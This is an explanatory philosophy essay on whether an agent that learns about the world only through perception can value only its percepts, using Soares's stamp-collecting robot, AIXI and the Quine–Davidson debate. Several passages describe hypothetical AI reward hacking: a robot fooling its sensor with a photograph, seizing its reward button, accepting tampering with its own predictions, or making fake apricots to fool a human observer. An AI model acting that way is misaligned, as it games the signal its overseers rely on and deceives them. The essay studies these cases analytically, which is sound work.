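# Does an agent that knows the world only through perception value only its perceptions?

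## What the argument says

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program or a warehouse robot. Each signal is called a percept, and it might be a camera image, a pressure on the skin or a number on a data channel. People usually describe an agent's goals as being about the world. For example, a parent wants a child to be safe, and a chess program plays to win. According to a common argument, these descriptions are strictly speaking false, because an agent only ever receives percepts, so its goal must really be about its percepts or something else inside it. The argument is related to psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people pursue only their own pleasure, and it also appears in technical writing about AI.

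Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, presents the reasoning as a story in his essay "The Stamp Collector" (2015). Some philosophers find a robot that collects trinkets. Whatever options they give it, the robot takes the one that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It passes over dice, bottle caps and twigs unless it predicts that it can trade them for stamps within a turn or two, so the philosophers call it the stamp collector. Then they learn that a program runs on a processor in the robot's head. The program is too complicated for them to follow, but they work out that it builds a model of the world using only a few sensors, on the robot's eyes and inside its inventory. One philosopher now objects that the robot can't be a stamp collector, because it has no access to its real inventory. Another agrees and says the robot must instead be maximizing a stamp counter inside its head.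 The rest are satisfied and stop wondering how the robot works.

Soares thinks the philosophers are wrong, and his story goes on to a test in which someone offers to raise the counter directly. But their change of mind is odd even before the test, because the robot is making the same choices as before and they have only learned a fact about its wiring. Their conclusion depends on inferring what the robot is after from how it gets its information.

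### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. All of an agent's evidence about the world arrives as percepts.
2. So the agent has access only to its percepts.
3. An agent can value only what it has access to.
4. So what the agent values is its percepts.

Step 1 is close to a truism. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, note that an agent's choice can depend on everything it has perceived so far but not on anything it hasn't perceived. They add that agents may also start with built-in knowledge. For example, a robot might leave the factory already knowing what stamps look like. This doesn't weaken the step much, since the robot would still have to perceive where the stamps are today.

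Step 2 introduces the word "access", which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, it means epistemic access, the route by which an agent gets evidence about something, and step 2 just restates step 1. On the strong reading, percepts are the only things the agent is ever aware of, which is a theory of perception that philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* describes the view that when an illusion makes a green tomato look red to someone, that person is aware of a red item, a sense datum, which is distinct from the tomato. Direct realists reject this and hold that perceivers are directly aware of physical things, such as a table or part of its surface. A reader can therefore accept step 1 and still reject step 2 on the strong reading.

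People usually leave step 3 unstated. Soares's philosophers say only that maximizing real stamps would be impossible because the inventory is outside the robot's head. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc 2009) sets out an earlier version of the argument, in order to refute it, and that version has the same gap. It starts from the claim that the state of your mind "screens off" the outside world from your decisions, meaning that if someone knew the state of your mind completely, learning about the world as well would not help them predict your decisions. The conclusion is that your utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes you prefer, must take a mind-state as its input, and that you can only choose between anticipated experiences. The screening-off claim doesn't mention value, so the conclusion relies on step 3 as an unstated premise.

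A published example appears in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who worked on AI agents that deceive themselves. Hibbard wrote that the ideal would be to define an agent's utility function directly on the state of the environment, but that this is "impossible since agents do not have direct access to their environments." He proposed defining it on the agent's inferred model of the environment instead. He was advising designers on what they can write down, not defending the view that agents care only about their own internal states. Still, he concludes directly from the lack of access that such a utility function is impossible, and a reader who takes this as a claim about what agents can value has accepted step 3 without noticing.

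### The robot in technical terms

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats a percept as an observation, possibly with a reward. It writes the history up to time $t$ as $a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t$, where each $a$ is an action and each $e$ is the percept that follows it. For the robot, $a_1$ might be reaching for a stamp, and $e_1$ the next camera frame plus a reading from the inventory sensor.

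The robot's world model is its internal account of what is out there and how it changes, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Some quantities in that model are latent variables, which the robot doesn't observe and has to infer from percepts. For example, it infers the number of stamps in the inventory from a sensor reading, as a driver infers the amount of fuel from a gauge.

Now the two rival accounts of the robot can be given as two utility functions. Let $s$ be a state of the world, $h$ the history so far and $a$ an action. If the robot values stamps, it picks the action that maximizes

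$$\sum_s P(s \mid h, a)\,\text{stamps}(s),$$

the number of stamps it expects to have. If the robot values its sensor readings, it picks the action that maximizes

$$\sum_e P(e \mid h, a)\,\text{reading}(e),$$

the reading it expects to get. Suppose the robot has five stamps. It can take a sixth, or it can slide a photograph in front of the sensor that makes the sensor read fifteen. Suppose also that its world model is accurate about both options. A robot with the stamp function scores them 6 and 5 and takes the stamp, while a robot with the reading function scores them 6 and 15 and takes the photograph. The robot that takes the stamp is a world-valuing agent: its utility depends on states of the world, whether or not it observes them. The one that takes the photograph is a percept-valuing agent, whose utility depends only on its percepts. On any day when nobody offers a photograph and the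 sensor works, they behave alike.

In machine learning, a reward signal is a number that a learning system receives as an indication of how well it is doing. The robot in the story has none, but its owner could add one by pressing a button each time a stamp goes into the inventory. Wireheading means producing the signal of success directly instead of achieving the success it is meant to indicate. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the name to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire into their brains' pleasure centers. The photograph is a mild case of wireheading. If the owner has installed a reward button, a robot that values the reward can do better by taking over the button. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe that outcome for an agent that gets its instructions from programmers through such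 a button. The agent gets more reward by controlling the signal than by working out what the programmers want.

### Learning from, moved by, and about

People who accept the argument use the word "access" in a way that blurs three relations between the robot and the world. First, the robot learns about the stamps from its percepts, which give it epistemic access to them. Second, an inner state moves it to act, in this case the program's prediction of how many stamps each option will bring. Third, its goal concerns some thing or state of affairs, which is the object of value. The argument's supporters show that the robot learns from sensors and that something in its head causes its movements, then draw a conclusion about the object of value, which they haven't examined.

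Hibbard gives an example that distinguishes the evidence for a judgment, the model that produces it, and the thing valued. His dogs are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. His evidence is the silence and whatever he saw earlier. His mental model of the dogs produces the judgment, and he says he evaluates his motives with this model rather than with his observations. But the motive itself, as he describes it, is the dogs' happiness. He adds that this gives him a reason to avoid delusions that would make his model of the dogs inaccurate, which would be a strange reason if he cared only about having a model in which the dogs were happy.

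One could argue that Hibbard is mistaken about himself and that he valued the model's cheerfulness all along. Introspection is weak evidence against that. But this is a fourth claim, added to the facts about hearing and modelling, and it needs its own support.

De Blanc, who locates the confusion slightly differently, points out that a person evaluating a plan does the whole calculation in their present mind, by extrapolating possible futures. Each future may contain an extrapolated version of the person, having experiences. The argument shows that the inputs to the calculation are in the present mind. Its defenders conclude that the inputs must describe the future mind, but the inputs could equally describe how many people are alive in that future, or how many of them have ice cream.

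### Four versions of the conclusion

The argument is also hard to pin down because its conclusion varies. The numbered version ends with a claim about percepts, but Soares's philosophers ended with a claim about a counter, which is not a percept. People who use the argument reach at least four different conclusions, often without noticing that they differ.

Sometimes the agent values the percept itself, such as the image on the camera or the reading from the sensor. This is the version the photograph would satisfy. De Blanc calls the corresponding utility function "perception-determined", although his own example, pleasure minus pain, is already partly about feelings.

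Sometimes the argument says that the agent values an internal representation, such as a robot's count of its stamps. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sorts utility functions by whether they range over the environment, observations, internal states, actions, or some combination of these. It distinguishes an observation from the internal state that interprets it. In humans, many observations lead to the same internal state. The robot could see its stamps from the left or from the right and store the same count. If it valued the count, it would have no preference between the two images, and it would gain if someone wrote a larger number into the memory location that holds the count.

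In another version of the argument, the agent values a pleasant feeling. De Blanc's imagined opponent argues that someone who would die to save others must expect enough satisfaction in their last moments to outweigh a lifetime. Applying this version to the robot requires also assuming that the robot feels anything at all, and its sensors and its model of the world are no evidence that it does.

In some versions of the argument, what the agent values is its reward signal. The reward is usually one percept among others, but it has a special role in training, so this version comes naturally to people who work on machine learning. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent has two percepts, a video image and a reward that it gets when a human observer sees an apricot and presses a button. Whether the apricot is really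 there is a latent variable. As long as the observer presses the button only for real apricots, pursuing the reward and pursuing the apricot lead to the same behavior. They diverge if the agent can easily make fakes that fool the observer, or can gain control of the button. An agent that valued the reward would be satisfied with a convincing fake.

Evidence that the robot doesn't value one of these things doesn't show that it doesn't value the others. If it turns down an offer to raise its counter, it may still want the photograph over its sensor. Proof that it has no feelings would rule out the pleasant feeling, but not the percept, the counter or the reward. If the robot seized its reward button, that would be good evidence that it values reward, but no evidence that it cares what its camera shows. A defender who meets a counterexample can switch from the sensor to the counter and then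 to a feeling, and each switch can look like a clarification even though it is a new claim.

### Why people believe it

The argument starts from a true premise, that the robot depends on its sensors for every fact about today's stamps, and if they fail, so will its collecting. One commenter under de Blanc's post argued more precisely that an agent has to reconstruct the state of the world from what it has perceived before it can apply a utility function defined on the world, so every such function it can actually calculate is also a function of its perceptions. This is right about the calculation, at least if built-in knowledge is held fixed. The stamp-valuing robot's score for each option depends on the history, $h$, just as the reading-valuing robot's does. But the two robots give the photograph different scores from the same history, so the fact that a robot's scores depend on $h$ doesn't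 determine which of the two it is.

The other reason is that some agents do value percepts. The best-known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects to receive. Wyeth and Hutter observe that AIXI in its original form models only agents that maximize an external reward signal, and they extend it to a wider class of utility functions. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, objects that an agent of this type "treats its perceptual stream as its universe" and is interested in the outside world only as a latent variable, a construct for predicting what it will observe next. The conclusion at step 4 is correct for such an agent.

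It is correct because of how Hutter defined the agent, though, and he could have defined it differently. Another commenter under de Blanc's post made the same point about AI theory more generally, saying that researchers gave their agents utility functions determined by perception in order to prove theorems, not because they were confused. Russell and Norvig instead define an agent's success by the states of the environment. They don't use the agent's own opinion of how it is doing, because the agent could then achieve perfect rationality just by deluding itself.

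## Does the conclusion follow?

On the weak reading of "access", steps 1 and 2 are true of the robot that takes the stamp and leaves the photograph. Step 4 is false of it, because it values stamps, so steps 1 and 2 don't entail step 4. A defender can reply that the robot only seems to value stamps, but that reply needs another premise.

Step 3 is meant to be that premise, and it helps only if "access" keeps one meaning throughout. On the weak reading, the robot has access to its stamps, so step 3 allows it to value them. To exclude the stamps, step 3 has to mean that an agent can value only what it has *direct* access to, which is a much larger claim. A defender could also try the premise that an action is always for the sake of whatever inner state caused it, or that an agent must value equally any two outcomes that would look the same to it.

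### Valuing only what is directly accessible

Soares says that the philosophers in his story make the homunculus error, which is to imagine a little person inside the head who watches what the senses deliver and works the controls. If the robot had a homunculus, it might see the stamp counter directly and know about the inventory only by report. But the robot contains only a program, and the counter is a pattern in a memory register, which is a physical thing, like a stamp. Soares argues that the program has no more "true access" to the register than to the inventory. To use the number, the program has to run an instruction that copies it somewhere else, and a faulty circuit can corrupt the copy.

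This starts a regress. If the robot can't value its stamps because a sensor stands between them and the program, then it can't value the sensor's reading either, because a wire and a stored copy stand between the reading and the program. It can't value the stored copy either, because the processor has to load it before using it. A defender who stops at any of these points allows the robot to value something it reaches through intermediate steps, and by that standard, it can value the stamps too.

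The defender could choose the number that the processor is working on at the moment of decision. The program may have direct access to that number. But the number is already there when the robot acts, so no action can bring it about. Goals concern what will happen, and an agent has no direct access to anything in its future, including its future percepts. The robot that takes the photograph does so to get a reading of fifteen that doesn't exist yet. It has to predict that reading, just as the other robot has to predict its stamps. If valuing something required direct access to it, there could be no percept-valuing agents either.

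The defender has a better case with conscious creatures. Someone in pain doesn't seem to find out about it through an instrument, so feelings might be a natural place to stop, unlike a register. But that covers only the pain they have now. A person who books a dental appointment wants to avoid next month's toothache, which today they can only anticipate. If they can value the absence of a pain they don't yet feel, valuing something doesn't require direct access to it, and the defender needs another reason why they can't value a child's safety.

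The same reasoning would apply to beliefs. If a belief could concern only what the believer has direct access to, the robot's belief that it has fifteen stamps would really be a belief that its sensor reads fifteen. Suppose someone slides the photograph in front of the sensor, and the robot wrongly believes it has fifteen stamps when it has five. If that belief were about the reading, it would be right, and no fake could fool anyone.

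The philosophers would be in trouble too. They began with a belief about the robot's wiring, which they know about only from looking at it. Step 1 is itself a claim about sensors and a world beyond them, so someone whose beliefs concerned only percepts couldn't believe it. Anyone who accepts step 1 has already allowed that thoughts can be about things outside the head, and needs to explain why wants can't be. (How a belief comes to be about a distant thing is a further question, over which W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson disagreed.)

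### Two older criticisms

The same pattern appears in a dispute over whether anything exists outside minds. In 1710 George Berkeley argued that a person who tries to conceive of trees in a park with nobody there to perceive them is still thinking of the trees, and so hasn't conceived of anything existing outside a mind. In 1910 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry used the name "ego-centric predicament" for the fact that nobody can mention a thing without someone having it in mind. He argued in *Present Philosophical Tendencies* (1912) that the predicament "proves nothing at all." Neuber (2022) explains Perry's objection in *Perry, the 'Ego-Centric Predicament', and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy*. One can infer from the predicament that all known things are known, which is redundant, but it doesn't follow that all things are known.

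The same choice arises for the argument about value. The robot can deliberately pursue only stamps that its program represents in some way. This is nearly a truism, and it doesn't follow that the robot is pursuing the representation. Perry thought Berkeley's mistake came from assuming that a thing can have only one role. The letter "a" is the second letter of "man", but it would be silly to define it that way, since it is also the fifth letter of "mortal". Likewise, the robot's program represents the sixth stamp, but the stamp is also a piece of paper that was on the table before the robot came in.

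Perry also explained why the predicament isn't even good inductive evidence. Every tree that anyone has observed was an observed tree, but this would be true whether or not there were unobserved trees. He compared the inference to that of someone who knows only English and concludes that it is the only intelligible language, because everyone they understand speaks it. Someone who watches the robot on ordinary days has a similar problem. Each new stamp also raises the counter, so they can't tell from those days whether the robot is after stamps or a higher count. But anyone with access to the robot's memory can separate the two by raising the counter without adding a stamp. Berkeley's reader has no comparable test, because nobody can observe an unobserved tree.

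The Australian philosopher David Stove judged such reasoning more harshly. Franklin (2002) recounts in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* that Stove ran a competition in 1985 to find the worst argument in the world, judged equally on how bad the argument was and how widely philosophers had endorsed it. He awarded himself the prize for the inference that we cannot know things as they are in themselves, because we can know them only as they are related to us, or only through our own forms of perception or concepts. Stove parodied this by arguing that we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves, because we can eat them only under the physiological and chemical conditions for being eaten. Similar reasoning would also imply that the robot can't collect stamps, because it can do so only by using sensors and a model.

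Stove was attacking an argument about knowledge, so his verdict applies to value only by analogy. Franklin also limits the verdict by granting that perceptual experience depends on what is inside the head, human or robotic, and that explaining how anyone gets from there to knowledge of the world is a real problem. He thinks the argument is so bad because it immediately concludes that no one can. Someone who wants to limit what agents can value may still look for a reason, but the mere fact that percepts come between an agent and the world isn't one.

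### Causes and aims

A defender who gives up on direct access can argue instead from what causes actions. An engineer could truthfully explain that the robot reached for the sixth stamp because its program had computed a score of 6 for reaching and 5 for the photograph. That score is inside the robot, and it made the arm move. If an action is done for the sake of whatever inner state caused it, the robot reached for the stamp for the sake of the score.

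But the robot had the 6 before it moved. G. E. Moore raised this difficulty for psychological hedonism in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose Moore wants a glass of port. He says the idea of drinking it gives him pleasure now, and this pleasure helps produce the desire. He is willing to grant that some such pleasure is among the causes of every desire, though he won't vouch for it as psychology. But psychological hedonism requires that he be thinking of a future pleasure and want that pleasure, not the port. Moore uses F. H. Bradley's phrase to distinguish between "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure." Both sides can say that he wants the port because of pleasure, and Moore believed this shared wording was the main reason people held the doctrine.

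Moore says that if pleasure were the only thing he desired, he might as well drink wormwood, which is bitter, so the port must be part of what he desires. A hedonist can answer that Moore expects pleasure from port and not from wormwood, and chooses the port as a means to that pleasure. Moore's remark about timing is harder to answer. He already has the pleasure of thinking about port while he still wants something, so that pleasure can't be what he is trying to get.

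The premise also implies too many aims. The charge in the robot's battery and the current in its motor are inner states that help cause the reach, just as the score does. Yet the robot doesn't reach in order to have a charged battery, and reaching drains it. A person who runs from a bear out of fear isn't running in order to be afraid. A defender may say that they are running in order to *stop* being afraid. Perhaps they are, but the fear ends only after they start running, so its end didn't cause them to run. The defender has replaced the cause with an expected result, and must still show that this result, rather than getting away from the bear, is what matters to the runner.

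A complete causal account of an agent's insides also leaves room for an aim outside it. Franklin uses a pocket calculator to make a similar point about knowledge. When someone enters 2+2, the wiring explains why the display shows 4. But the explanation also has to include the fact that 2+2 is 4, because the designers arranged the wiring to follow arithmetic. Similarly, if an engineer built the robot to collect stamps, its circuits give reaching a higher score because reaching gets a stamp.

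### Outcomes that would look the same

The most tempting premise is that an agent must value two outcomes equally if they would look the same to it. This premise relies on neither a homunculus nor a confusion between causes and aims. Many people find it plausible because they think a difference they will never notice can't matter to them.

It certainly makes the argument valid. Let $e(s)$ be all the percepts the agent would ever receive if the world turned out as $s$, and let $U$ be its utility function. The premise is that whenever $e(s) = e(s')$, $U(s) = U(s')$. If so, anyone who knew the percepts could work out the utility without knowing anything else about the outcome. In other words, there is some function $f$ such that

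$$U(s) = f(e(s)).$$

The premise is the definition of a percept-valuing agent, so it restates the conclusion. The argument no longer uses steps 1 and 2, and the premise needs independent support.

A hypothetical parent has to choose between two futures. In the first, her child is well, but someone will tell her that the child has died, and she will never learn otherwise. In the second, the child dies, but the parent will receive cheerful, convincing letters in the child's name for the rest of her life. She will forget making the choice, so she can't learn the truth by remembering it.

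The future in which the child lives will look to the parent like one in which she has died, and the future in which she dies will look like one in which she is well. If outcomes that look the same must have the same value, the first is as bad for the parent as a real bereavement and the second is as good as having a living child. A parent who would rather get good news than bad must therefore prefer the future in which the child dies.

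A parent can prefer the first future instead, knowing that it means years of grief for herself. The premise is about what an agent *must* value, so a single coherent preference of this kind refutes it, and this one is coherent. She won't be able to tell later whether the news is true, but she is choosing now, when she knows which future has the living child in it. She can rank the futures by that difference.

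The premise may owe some of its appeal to a similar principle that is true. If an agent, when it chooses, assigns each possible state of the world the same probability under two actions, it has to score those actions equally. In the notation used for the robot, if $P(s \mid h, a) = P(s \mid h, b)$ for every $s$, the expected number of stamps is the same for $a$ and $b$. But this principle holds for any utility function, including one that counts stamps. It applies to options that the agent can't tell apart in advance, and the parent can tell the two futures apart in advance.

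One could object that the parent picks the first future only to avoid the horror of choosing her child's death. But the horror would last only until she forgot the choice, while the grief would last for decades, so it would be odd for someone interested only in her own experiences to choose the grief. The horror also needs an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism considers a similar account of a soldier's self-sacrifice, that he acted to spare himself years of guilt. It replies that guilt may presuppose that he already wanted to do what he thought was right, and not for his own benefit. Similarly, a parent who cared only about the news would have no obvious reason to be horrified at arranging for good news. How people actually choose is an empirical question, and Joseph Butler's reply to hedonism and Robert Nozick's experience machine are both relevant to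 it.

### Fulfilled desires and satisfied people

In the first future, the parent gets what she wanted and feels no satisfaction. This sounds like a contradiction because "satisfied" can describe either a desire or a person. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* surveys the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they want. On standard forms of that view, a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. One can accept this definition without accepting the theory of well-being. A desire can then be fulfilled without the person finding out, much as a belief can be true without the believer finding out. So the claim that people only want their desires satisfied is trivial if it means that they want what they want, but it is a bold psychological claim if "satisfied" refers to a feeling.

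Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, identifies another sense, in which a desire is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. A desire can be fulfilled without being satisfied in this sense. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, and so have what they desire, while the desire continues. A pill that erased someone's hunger would end the desire without satisfying it.

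Shaw also warns against assuming that whatever ends a desire must be what the desire was for. He quotes Wittgenstein's objection to Bertrand Russell, who seemed to assume this. On that assumption, if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away their appetite, they must have wanted the punch. Relief is a more plausible object of desire than a punch, but the inference is no better. When a parent hears that a missing child is safe, relief ends the worry, but that doesn't make relief what the parent was hoping for.

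Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists similar cases that philosophers use in writing about well-being: a spouse whose happiness depends on trusting a partner who deceives her, a man whose supposed friends secretly despise him, and a woman who dies falsely believing that her important project succeeded. According to Hawkins, most philosophers take such cases to show that well-being depends on more than mental states. But what is good for people is a different question from what they value. Someone could hold that the deception did the spouse no harm as long as she never found out, and still agree that she wanted a faithful partner and didn't have one.

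### The counter test

The robot may still value its counter, but its wiring doesn't prove that it does. Soares agrees that an engineer could build a machine that values its counter. Its program would model the world, predict how each action would change the world and thus the number at one location in memory, and pick the action that made that number highest. He thinks the hypothesis that the robot works this way is more complicated than the hypothesis that its program simply predicts stamps, and he counts that against it. But he still considers it a real explanation that an experiment could test.

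In his story, an experimenter finds a way to increase the robot's counter and lets it choose between taking one stamp and taking none but having its counter go up by ten. The philosophers are sure that it will choose the ten, but it takes the stamp. It does the same when the experimenter offers to raise the counter by a number far too large to write out. When the experimenter starts offering to set the counter to its maximum, the robot takes the stamp without waiting to hear the full offer.

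Soares made the robot up, so this result is not evidence about real agents. It shows what evidence against the counter hypothesis would look like. The test works only if the robot's world model is accurate about both options. A robot that valued its counter but didn't understand the offer would also take the stamp, because as far as it knew, only the stamp would raise the counter. The experimenter could check the robot's understanding by making a higher counter lead to more stamps, for example by giving it ten stamps whenever the counter passed a certain number. A robot that understood the offer would then accept it.

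The philosophers don't ask about any of this. After the robot's first refusal, they decide that refusing must be worth more than ten points of "stampyness", which they describe as the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its counter. When the robot refuses the enormous number, they conclude that the stampyness of refusing must grow with the size of the offer. After the last refusal, they propose another counter for "micro-stampyness", which the robot gets at the instant it selects an action, before anyone can interfere.

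By now the philosophers have a theory that fits any choice the robot could make. For any record of its behavior, we can define $v(a)$ as 1 for each action it took and 0 for each action it passed up. The robot maximizes $v$ defined this way whatever it does, even if it takes the counter every time. The philosophers have found nothing in the robot's head that corresponds to $v$, though calling it "stampyness" suggests that something there does. They could make the idea testable again by saying where in memory the stampyness is and predicting what the robot will do when someone offers to raise it, but this would return them to their position before the first offer.

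Henry Sidgwick saw the same problem with "pleasant". In *Methods of Ethics* (1907), he noted that if the word merely means whatever attracts the will, it is a tautology that we desire what is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about self-interest. If it just means satisfying one's preferences, whatever they are, psychological egoism becomes trivially true, which isn't what its defenders were hoping for. (The mathematical trick of rewriting a goal as a function of an agent's history raises a related issue.)

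Inner rewards are sometimes real, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln is arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stops to save some piglets from drowning. His companion says he has just refuted himself. Lincoln replies that he did it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had left them there.

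Peace of mind is a real feeling, unlike stampyness, so evidence could show that his explanation is wrong. If he would have refused a pill that let him leave the piglets and forget them, he wanted something besides peace of mind. If he then said that refusing the pill had given him an even deeper peace, he would be doing what the philosophers did with the robot.

### Predicted stamps

The defender's best reply is that micro-stampyness is at least partly real. The robot computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. This score is a prediction inside the robot's head. So even the robot that turns down every offer to raise its counter is maximizing *predicted* stamps rather than stamps.

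All of this is true up to the last clause. "Maximizing predicted stamps" can describe two robots. One picks the action that it predicts will lead to the most stamps. The other picks the action that will lead it to make the highest prediction. To see the difference, suppose that the robot has five stamps, as before, and can either take a sixth or let someone tamper with its program so that it will predict a million stamps from then on.

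The robot that uses its predictions takes the stamp, because its program, which nobody has tampered with yet, predicts that it would have six stamps if it does and five if it accepts the tampering. The robot that wants a high prediction compares six with a million and accepts the tampering. Both act on predictions inside their heads, but the first ranks outcomes by the number of stamps in them, while the second ranks them by what its own program will later predict.

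A driver who plans a route with a map is like the robot that takes the stamp. The map is in the car with her, and she picks the road that is shortest on it because she wants a short drive. If she only wanted a short line on the map, she could redraw it. If the map is wrong and the drive takes an extra hour, she has made a mistake by her own standards. The robot makes the same kind of mistake if it takes a box that it predicts will hold ten stamps and the box is empty. Its prediction was high, but it failed to get the stamps it was after. As Soares puts it, a program doesn't have to contain reality to affect it. If the robot's model matches the world well enough, acting on predictions about stamps will tend to get it more stamps.

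This answer assumes that the quantity in the robot's model is a number of stamps. A programmer can name a variable "stamps", but the name doesn't determine what the variable stands for. If the variable followed the sensor reading whenever the reading and the inventory differed, the robot would take the photograph, and the name would be wrong.

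## How a belief or a goal can be about something distant

The stamp robot's program has a variable that its programmer named "stamps". The robot's wiring doesn't prevent this variable from standing for stamps, but that doesn't explain why it would. When light bounces off a stamp, it makes a pattern on the camera's sensor, which sets off a series of signals that increase the variable by one. The variable depends on every link in this chain, so something has to make it about the stamp rather than the pattern on the sensor.

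Philosophers call causes at or near the sensor "proximal" and causes further out in the world "distal". The American philosophers Quine and Davidson disagreed for years about which kind gives a sentence its meaning.

### Quine and Davidson

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist can observe only what is happening when people agree or disagree with a sentence. Quine therefore defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations of the sense organs that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, quotes Quine insisting that the linguist has to match stimulations, not animals. A good enough fake rabbit would cause the same stimulations as a real one, so people would say "Gavagai"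 when they saw it.

Davidson called the view that sensory stimulations determine meaning a proximal theory. In "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990), he urged Quine to adopt a distal theory instead, in which two people's sentences have the same meaning if the same objects and events would cause them to assent and dissent. He imagined a man whose senses are so unusual that a passing warthog gives him exactly the stimulations Davidson gets from a rabbit. The man says "Gavagai!" If stimulations determine meaning, Davidson has to translate this as "Lo, a rabbit", and the man is wrong, because there is only a warthog. With stranger senses, a speaker could be wrong about almost everything while all his beliefs fit his stimulations. Davidson thought that anyone who noticed this about other people would have to wonder whether they were in the same position. He concluded that tying meaning to stimulation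 leads to scepticism about the senses.

Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, replies that Davidson mixes the two theories. Davidson uses the man's stimulations to decide what his sentence means, but uses the warthog to decide whether it is true. A consistent proximal theorist would use the stimulations for both, and the man would be right because he is having the stimulations that go with his sentence. On this theory, even a brain in a vat, whose inputs all come from a mad scientist, would have mostly true beliefs. Scepticism doesn't arise, because nobody whose sentences fit their stimulations can be wrong about the world.

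Greimann rejects the proximal theory for a different reason. It makes the truth of "Snow is white" depend on the speaker and not on snow. He compares it to a theory that Gottlob Frege attacked, in which "the Moon" refers to an idea in the speaker's mind. If one person says that the Moon revolves around the Earth and another denies it, each is describing an idea in their own mind, so they don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". Greimann thinks this would make scientific communication impossible. The proximal theory would have a similar effect on shared goals. Two parents who want their child to be safe would want different things, because each would want percepts of their own.

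Davidson's distal theory has its own difficulties. Bergström (2001), in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, describes looking out of a window and believing that it is raining when someone is watering the lawn. If the cause on that occasion determined the meaning of "It's raining", the sentence would mean that someone was watering the lawn, and it would be true. In another example, a man puts on spectacles that make green things stimulate his eyes as red things used to, so he says "That's red" when he looks at something green. As Bergström understands the distal theory, the man's word "red" now means "green". Bergström finds it more natural to say that the word means what it always did and the man is wrong about the color.

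Bergström takes the spectacles case to support the proximal theory. But one could reach the same verdict by holding that "red" got its meaning from the red things the man learned the word from, before he put on the spectacles. On that view, a distal cause determines the meaning, but it need not be the present one.

The distal theorist also has to say where in the causal chain to stop, since, as Bergström points out, the causes go back much further than the rabbit. Davidson answered that the relevant cause is the one that stands out to both speakers and their interpreters. This may work for people learning each other's languages, but it doesn't help with an animal or a robot that nobody is interpreting.

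In 1965 Quine conceded that two people couldn't have the same stimulations unless their sensory receptors matched, a match that was implausible and, he thought, shouldn't matter. (Bergström uses the same fact against the warthog example, which assumes that two people can share a pattern of stimulation.) After Davidson's criticisms, Quine said he had moved to an intermediate position, on which a sentence is observational for a group if it is observational for each member and they would all agree in assenting or dissenting when they witnessed the occasion. People judge what someone else is witnessing by imagining themselves in that person's place. Quine later suggested that natural selection had given people similar innate standards for which perceptions are alike, so that two observers can agree about a rabbit even though their stimulations differ.

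Quine eventually wrote that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's. Vilardo finds this remark hard to accept, since Quine was interested in how people get from evidence to theories and never explained what determines the content of a sentence. Still, Quine continued to locate evidence at the nerve endings while saying that observation sentences are about the distal world. This combination shows that even if all evidence is sensory, it doesn't follow that all thought is about sensations.

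### The toad and the worm

A toad's midbrain has a cluster of cells, called T5(2) cells, that worms reliably activate. When the cells fire, the toad usually tries to catch something. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses these cells to explain the distality problem, which is how an inner state can be about a distant object. If the cells were about whatever reliably causes them to fire, they would be about worms, but also about worm-shaped patterns on the toad's retina. They could also never misrepresent anything. A small strip of cardboard moving lengthwise makes them fire too, so they would be about worms or cardboard, and a toad that snapped at the cardboard would have made no mistake.

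Many philosophers try to explain how an inner state can be mistaken by appealing to biological function, an approach called teleosemantics. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but is failing to perform it. Similarly, if a mechanism has the function of responding to a certain thing, the inner state it produces might be about that thing, even when something else triggers it.

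Function alone doesn't solve the distality problem. Toads that responded to worms ate better than toads that didn't, but they responded to worms *by* responding to patterns on their retinas. Natural selection favored both abilities, so the mechanism has both functions.

Karen Neander, who developed one version of teleosemantics, proposed choosing between the candidates by an asymmetry in the information they carry. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about a worm, but a worm doesn't carry information about the pattern, since it may be where no toad can see it. If one candidate carries information about another and not vice versa, Neander says, the inner state is about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a related version based on means and ends. The toad's visual system evolved to respond to retinal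 patterns as a means of responding to worms, not the reverse.

The philosopher Peter Schulte objected that Neander's asymmetry rule can pick out something too distant. Suppose that an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium and that, because toads need potassium, they catch the insect only when it is red. Redness then carries information about potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's cells are about potassium-rich food. But Neander thinks that perception represents visible surface properties, not hidden ones. The objection is a problem for her, though it doesn't support the view that the toad represents its own retina.

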